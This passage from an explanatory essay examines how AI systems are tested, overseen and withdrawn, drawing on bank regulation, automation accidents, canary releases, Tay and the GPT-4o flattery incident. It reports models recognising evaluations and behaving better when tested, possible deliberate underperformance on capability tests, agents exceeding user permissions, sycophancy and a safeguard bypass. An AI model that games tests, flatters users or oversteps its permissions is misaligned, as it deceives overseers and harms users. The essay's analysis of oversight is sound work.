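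The American Banker article argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but took a risk by not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test their AI. This prediction seems to have come true quickly. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

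According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also planned to publish a request for information from the industry "in the near future" that would cover generative and agentic AI. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and there was no sign of it by early December.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly for the systems that the April guidance had left out. The framework calls these systems "super intelligence", a term that a presidential order introduced in September for AI in general, so the name does not imply that a system is smarter than people. The OCC suggests matching controls to a system's possible consequences rather than to how advanced its technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than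 a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework says some older validation principles "may be instructive", but banks may need to adapt them to systems whose answers vary or whose vendors update them continuously. Banks may want to monitor rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask but doesn't define a good answer, and the law firm notes that none of this creates new expectations for banks.

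### No single right answer

A borrower repays a loan or defaults, so the bank eventually learns how good its estimate was. A summary of a customer's complaint has no such outcome to check it against. Two careful people would summarise the complaint differently, and a summary that leaves out one important sentence may look better than one that includes it. Lee and colleagues point out that developers therefore often compare an AI system with the people or software that did the job before, which nobody had formally certified either. It is useful to know that a model is no worse than the current staff, but both could still be unsafe. The model may also make fewer mistakes overall but more of the serious ones.

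Language models are also harder to test because they accept far more inputs. The credit-scoring formula takes a number of missed payments, from 0 to 12, and a share of income, from 0% to 100%. In whole numbers that makes 1,313 combinations, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. A user with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can write 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages to a language model. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to test, and small changes in wording can change the model's answer.

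Kelly and other Google researchers (2026) measured this effect in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

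Repetition alone can produce a gap of this size. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Their questions probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the questions started from known mistakes and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. For an operator, though, the worst answer often matters more than the average, and even a 3% failure rate can be unacceptable, as it would be for a bank's cash machine.

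### Systems that recognise a test

Validators also assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. The credit-scoring formula does, since it produces the same p from the same inputs in a back-test and in a branch, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In September 2015 US regulators revealed that the cars' software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise an official emissions test, and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

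Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can acquire a similar ability without anyone intending it, because they learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests and because many tests look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

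A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is better evidence than a transcript in which a model remarks that it is being tested, because it suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. A developer who had looked only at the ordinary test results would have been too optimistic about the model's behaviour.

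In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. They wrote that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities.

Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by giving a new model real past conversations to respond to. This works better for a chatbot than for an agent. To test whether an agent would misuse access to a company's payment system, a developer has to build a convincing copy of the system or risk real money.

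### Safety cases that have to change

A safety case can use evidence other than tests, but Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, explain that the traditional kind also depends on a stable system. For an aircraft's control system, engineers write down what it must do, analyse how each part could fail, and then show that the design meets the requirements. The argument stays valid until somebody changes the design.

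With a general-purpose model, developers discover many capabilities only after training, so they cannot trace each one to a requirement. The model's behavior also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use, and a company that rents a model may not control when the vendor changes it. Lee and colleagues accept that engineers have always dealt with uncertainty, including human error and gradual changes in how people use a system. They see AI as different because much of the uncertainty about it remains after the design is finished.

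They therefore recommend that developers state the conditions under which each claim holds and renew the evidence as the system changes. Suppose a bank's assistant answers questions about customers' accounts. The assistant's safety case might claim that fewer than one answer in 1,000 misstates a balance, provided the assistant runs on a particular version of the model and can read accounts but not move money. About 3,000 sampled answers without a mistake would support this claim with 95% confidence. The bank would keep sampling after release, and if the vendor updated the model or the bank let the assistant make payments, the claim would lapse until somebody tested it again.

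This works for balances because the bank can check each answer against its records. The bank has no records that show whether the assistant's advice on pensions was sound, and continually updating the safety case would not provide them.

Some developers of frontier models argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, such as a serious cyberattack. If that is true, it doesn't matter what the model would try to do. But the tests have to bring out everything the model can do, and a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly would pass. The argument also stops working as models improve. OpenAI can hardly use it for cyberattacks any more, since its models hacked Hugging Face, so its case now has to depend on how well it contains and monitors them.

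## People as the last safeguard

Tests always miss something, so most automated systems also rely on a person to watch the system, notice errors and take over. Pilots do this for an autopilot, and programmers do something similar when they read an agent's code before using it. This safeguard relies on the sixth assumption of the tool-reliability framing, that a person can step in when something goes wrong.

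Stepping in has four parts. The person has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. This works only if

t_detect + t_understand + t_decide + t_act ≤ T

where T is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which acting still helps. Suppose a pump in a chemical plant starts to overheat and will burst in ten minutes. An operator who notices after one minute, finds the cause in five, and needs two more to choose a valve and close it has two minutes to spare. If the pump will burst in ten seconds, the same operator can do nothing. Knight Capital's staff, whose risk screen gave no automatic warnings, lost most of their 45 minutes looking for the cause.

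### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that better automation often makes the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

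Automation also makes it harder for operators to take over in an emergency. An operator who has not controlled the plant by hand for months loses skill, and may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators who ran plants manually often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this, and probably faces an unusual problem that needs more skill than normal running.

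Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that those skills would be lost. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found what may be a similar loss of skill at four Polish clinics. After doctors had got used to AI that points out growths during colonoscopies, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of examinations done without it, down from 28%. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

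Automation can also hide a fault. If a valve slowly clogs, the controller keeps opening it further, and the output looks normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and to report unusual corrections as well as unusual results.

She still saw a role for people. Operators could control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She was stricter about processes that can go wrong within seconds. These need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

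### A minute to identify an aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, and a computer classifies them for the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

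A minute is plenty of time to press a button, but the crew had little with which to check the computer's answer:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used.
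- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

The crew's training made them even less likely to challenge the computer. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had practised against generic threats rather than false alarms. British investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew.

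In early April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that US Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Adding people is a poor safeguard when they all rely on similar information.

After the Tornado accident, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended checking each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and making the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement and control in Patriot batteries. Greater involvement and control help only if operators also get independent information, since a person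 made the final decision in the Tornado accident and the crew still died.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

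| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not expect her to enter the car's lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her |
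| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not considered that people might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

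Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun. If a crash was still avoidable afterwards, the car braked at up to 7 m/s². Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision.

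Besides the delay, Uber limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under this limit, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have cut the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph.

The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British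 test centre that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

The operator was the only remaining safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and had spent 34% of her driving time that evening looking down. About 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. People learn to stop watching when nothing goes wrong, and nothing had gone wrong then or on most of her 73 trips around the route.

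The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

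Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it started again, in Pittsburgh, it put two people in each car, limited the speed to 25 mph and used a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also removed the one-second delay, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on without conflicting with Uber's own system, and taught the software to expect people to cross anywhere. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Most of these changes made safety depend less on the operator.

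The law treated the operator as the main safeguard. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term fits the Patriot crew better than the Tempe operator, because she could have put her phone away.

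### Human judgement in weapons policy

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set rules on human control of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as an attack on a friendly aircraft. The causes it lists include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and coding errors. This is mostly the language of safety engineering. Two of these causes, poor interaction and degraded communications, had contributed to the Tornado accident.

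The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which replaced a 2012 directive, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target. The controls must make clear what the operator must do and what the weapon will do by itself, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The ethical principles that the directive adopts also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

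The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This is reasonable because nobody could approve the interception of 50 incoming rockets separately. But it means that some of the weapons that leave people the least time to step in also avoid the extra review.

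Even people inside the military have misread the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* mentions an army colonel working on drone defences who believed the policy forbade autonomy that it allowed without senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision changed little and did not adequately address the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

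According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and the 2023 text applies until a new one replaces it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it requires: supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how weapons select targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The Patriot crew already had supervision and manual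 control, so a requirement for adequate monitoring data would have been more useful to them.

### Approving what agents do

People who oversee AI agents are often under no time pressure, because a coding agent that needs permission to delete a file can wait overnight for an answer. But the agent may make hundreds of requests, and the person may not know enough to judge them. *AI and the ironies of automation* compares office workers who oversee agents with Bainbridge's plant operators.

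If an agent makes 200 approval requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes 100 minutes. Someone who runs five such agents would spend more than eight hours a day on approvals, so they will either check less carefully or stop checking.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Careful users would also approve most requests if most were harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users were careless. But people who give the same answer all day tend to stop reading the requests. At Citigroup, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

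Many users stop approving actions one at a time. In a study of Claude Code published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That may be a sensible use of their time, but Bainbridge thought people were bad at it.

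It is easier to give operators more time than more expertise. Bainbridge pointed out that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, its operators cannot reliably tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The task is more manageable when answers are easier to check than to produce, but many are not.

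Doctors trained to use AI can still miss its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while the doctors who received only correct advice scored 85%. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 24 percentage points. The trial was small, and it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

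### Checking less, but better

People do not have to check everything. One alternative is to check a random sample. If a share *f* of an agent's actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* actions contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are harmful, a reviewer who checks 300 actions a day has a 26% chance of seeing a harmful one on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. By then the agents will have taken about 100 harmful actions. Sampling works well for discovering that an agent keeps making the same mistake, such as entering invoices under the wrong account, but poorly for preventing a single disastrous payment. It also assumes that the reviewer will recognise a harmful action.

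Companies can also sort actions into tiers and require approval only for those that are hard to undo. If 1% of the 10,000 actions fall into this group and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, compared with 333 hours to check them all. With only 100 requests a day, the reviewer is also more likely to stay alert. But this moves much of the responsibility to whoever sorts the actions. A simple rule, such as "every payment above $500 needs approval", is hard to get around by accident, while a model that judges which actions are risky can misclassify one, as the Patriot's computer did.

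A second model can do some of the checking. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode for Claude Code in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may go ahead. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had allowed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. That is far too high for a safety function in a factory, but the classifier may still be better than a user who approves almost everything, though it could be worse than one who reads each request carefully.

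A reviewing model does not get bored, and it can read more code in a minute than a person can in a day. But it may miss the same errors as the first model, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Companies can test for this by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewing model finds. They can test human reviewers the same way, as airports sometimes do by adding fake images of weapons to scans of bags. These tests also give human reviewers something to find, which addresses part of Bainbridge's complaint about displays on which nothing happens.

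## Staged release and rollback

Testers and reviewers always miss some faults, so internet companies also limit how many people a new fault can reach. They give a new version of their software to a few users first, compare it with the old version, and then extend the release or withdraw it. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) explains that so many releases had caused outages that Google's engineers now assume every new version may contain a bug.

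The method depends on the seventh assumption of the tool-reliability framing, that failures show quickly and operators can undo them. A failure has to show in the company's measurements before the new version reaches everyone, and withdrawing that version has to restore the earlier state. An online shop usually meets both conditions. If its new checkout page doesn't load, the error count jumps within minutes, and customers can pay again once the old page is back.

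### Canary releases

Engineers call the first small release a canary, after the birds that coal miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the process:

1. The company sends a small share of its traffic, such as 5%, to the new version (the canary). The rest stays with the old version (the control).
2. Software compares the two, for instance by how many requests fail and how long answers take.
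3. If the canary does clearly worse, the software sends all traffic back to the old version or alerts an engineer.
4. If the two do about equally well, the company raises the canary's share in stages until it reaches 100%.

In Google's example, the new version fails 20% of requests. Because it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Suppose the service handles a million requests a day, spread evenly, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw the new version. About 210 requests would fail, compared with about 4,200 if the new version had received all the traffic.

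An overall error rate of 1% is easy to miss, so the company has to count errors separately for each version. It also has to run both versions at the same time, because if it compared the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday, it might mistake the start of the working week for a fault. Google recommends no more than about a dozen measurements, because each one can raise false alarms. Operators who get too many false alarms may ignore the canary or switch it off, just as fighter pilots objected to unnecessary pull-ups.

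Canaries are much worse at finding rare faults. In the same service, the canary receives 50,000 requests on its first day. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring that day, and if it does occur, somebody still has to recognise it.

There is some evidence that the method prevents failures. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those its users would notice. The estimate is Waze's own, but it is plausible because new releases cause so many outages. The method is still in use now that AI writes more of the code. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) reports that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases.

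### Feature flags and rollback

A feature flag lets a company switch one part of a program on or off without installing anything. Suppose a photo app has a new search function. The company installs the code on every server but leaves the flag off. It then assigns each user a fixed number from 0 to 99 and switches the function on for numbers 0 to 4, or about 5% of users. Raising the cut-off to 19 extends the function to about 20%, and the first users keep it. If something goes wrong, the company switches the flag off, and the function disappears within seconds.

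Leaving old flags in place is risky. A program with 20 flags has more than a million combinations of settings, too many to test. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), recommend regularly deleting code left over from abandoned experiments, and cite Knight Capital's losses as a warning.

If the whole version is faulty, the company rolls back to the previous one. A quick way to do this is to keep two complete copies of the system, one serving users and one on standby. Engineers install the new version on the standby copy and redirect the traffic to it. To roll back, they send the traffic back to the old copy. The drawback is needing twice as many computers.

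Rollback restores the old program but does not undo what the new one has already changed. If a faulty billing system has charged 10,000 customers twice, the old version will charge the next customer correctly, but someone still has to refund the 10,000. The old version also has to be safe. At Knight Capital it was not, and removing the new code made the losses worse.

### Google's additions for machine learning

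Google's engineers adapted these methods to machine learning. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) compares training a model to compiling a program, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Training turns code and data into a model, so the paper recommends that developers test the data like code and release the model like a program, with a canary and a way to roll back.

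Monitoring a model requires different measurements, because a model can return a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one. In advertising, the company soon learns whether a user clicked. In other cases, Breck and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of real inputs and checking the model's predictions against those labels. Sculley and colleagues also compare how often a model predicts an outcome with how often it occurs. If a filter marks 40% of messages as spam and only 20% are spam, something is wrong. But a filter that marked a random 20% of messages as spam would pass this check.

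Averages can hide serious failures. Breck and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy improves by 1% worldwide but drops by 50% in one country, and recommend setting separate limits for each important group of users. They also want developers to look for slow decline, in which each version is only slightly worse than the last. A tight limit on the drop from one version to the next catches sudden failures, and a looser, fixed limit catches gradual ones. The FDA prevents slow decline in medical devices by comparing each update with the original device.

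Changes to a model are also hard to separate. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a bank adds a new input to a credit-scoring model and retrains it, the weights of all the other inputs may change. Two changes that work well separately can therefore work badly together.

Rolling back a model can require restoring settings and other models too. For example, if a company chose its spam threshold to suit the new model's scores, the old model may block legitimate mail until somebody changes the threshold back. A company may also have trained other models on data that the faulty model influenced, such as clicks on products it recommended. Sculley and colleagues warn that such feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually. Because a rollback is an emergency procedure, Breck and colleagues want operators to practise it when there is no emergency.

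Even Google did not apply all of this consistently. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about 28 recommended tests and found that no test was used by more than 80% of the teams. Many teams used canaries, usually because their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do it again.

### Google Photos and Tay

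In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, in an album labelled "Gorillas". After he posted a screenshot on Twitter, Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. The app had been public for only a month, so Google may not have had an earlier version without the fault to roll back to.

Removing the label stopped the app from repeating this mistake, but it did not make the model better at telling people from animals. When Wired tested the app on 40,000 pictures in 2018, the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp" or "monkey". The New York Times found in 2023 that it still could not find gorillas. Google had prevented a deeply offensive error with little loss to users, but left the underlying problem in place for years.

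Ordinary measurements would probably not have revealed the fault. A mistake that affects one photo in 100,000 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, and it counts the same in an accuracy score as mistaking a cat for a dog. Testing each group of users separately, as Breck and colleagues later recommended, would have been more likely to reveal the fault if the test set contained enough photos of Black people and someone looked at the kinds of error as well as their number.

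Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager and learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, in some cases by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours.

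Microsoft had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users. But XiaoIce's success did not show how Tay would cope with people on Twitter who were trying to corrupt it. A small canary release might not have helped either, because the first few thousand users might not have included anyone who attacked it.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. It also wrote that it could not fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes" (quoted in MSPoweruser, *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it*). These statements are hard to reconcile, because learning from mistakes requires people to use the system. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided much of the problem by declining to discuss subjects such as politics and religion.

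After withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and it began posting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. A latch like the one on some fallback controllers, keeping Tay offline until somebody approved its return, would have made this less likely.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. All users had the update by the next day. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

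The rollback worked, but by then most users had been on the faulty version for about four days. OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this account "relatively thin" and compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good report on a technical outage.

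The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through the company's checks:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | The results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and questions on subjects such as suicide | No test before release tracked flattery |
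| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

The trial was a kind of canary release, but it failed to catch the fault. A web company can detect a broken checkout page because sales fall. But people often like flattery, so this fault may well have improved the ratings. A larger trial of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

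The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal in training. OpenAI also looks at these ratings in its trials, so the trial partly measured whether the model had learned to do what its training rewarded.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new reward signal, fresher data and better use of memory, had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. Sculley and colleagues had warned about such combinations ten years earlier.

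The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, although some were more worried about the model's tone than about flattery. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and released the update. It later described this as "the wrong call" and said that it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good. It also decided to add tests for flattery and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Letting a few experts block a release will sometimes delay a harmless update, but a delay does little harm compared with a fault that reaches hundreds of millions of people.

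The rollback restored the previous version of the model but could not undo the withdrawn version's effects on people, such as any decision to leave a job or end a relationship on its advice. The previous version may have had the same problem, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time.

### Slow harms

A canary only finds differences between two versions. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users come to depend on it harmfully, and the old and new versions are equally likely to cause this. The comparison will show no difference, however many users it includes. Google recommends checking absolute limits as well, but this works only if someone has decided how to measure dependence and how much of it is acceptable.

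Even when the new version is worse, dependence may take months to develop, and a canary usually lasts hours or days. A company can keep a small group of users on the old version for a year and compare them with everyone else, but by the time it has a result, it will probably have replaced the new version several times.

Dependence on a model also makes it harder to withdraw. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many people objected, some because they felt attached to the old model, so OpenAI restored access to it for paying users within days.

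### Recalling a hosted model

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because it hosts the model, meaning that the model runs on computers the company controls and users only send it requests. The clearest test of whether a company can recall a hosted model came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

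Anthropic had to go further than the order required because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Feature flags in general have this limit, since a company can switch something off for one group of users only if it knows who belongs to that group.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that less capable public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

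The recall worked technically, for a model that Anthropic said was available to hundreds of millions of people. It is much less clear that the recall made anyone safer, because Anthropic said nobody had shown it a case in which the technique led to harm, though it had an interest in saying so. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers went nearly three weeks without Fable 5, although they could still use Anthropic's other models.

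*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's new approach to AI models as a de facto licensing system and points out that its framework was not yet public in October. Under the stock exchanges' 2012 plan for a kill switch, trading firms would have known their limits and received a warning before the switch was used. The order to Anthropic took effect immediately, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

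### Published weights

None of this is possible once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that developers then "lose control". Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, copy it and change it, and the developer can't delete those copies.

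Limiting who gets a model's weights may not help for long. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

OpenAI tried a different kind of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published four versions of the model between February and November, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse before each later release. It found no strong evidence of misuse and eventually published the largest version. The delays gave researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not have taken back a version once it was published. Experience with a small model is also a weak guide to a larger one, which may have abilities the small one lacks.

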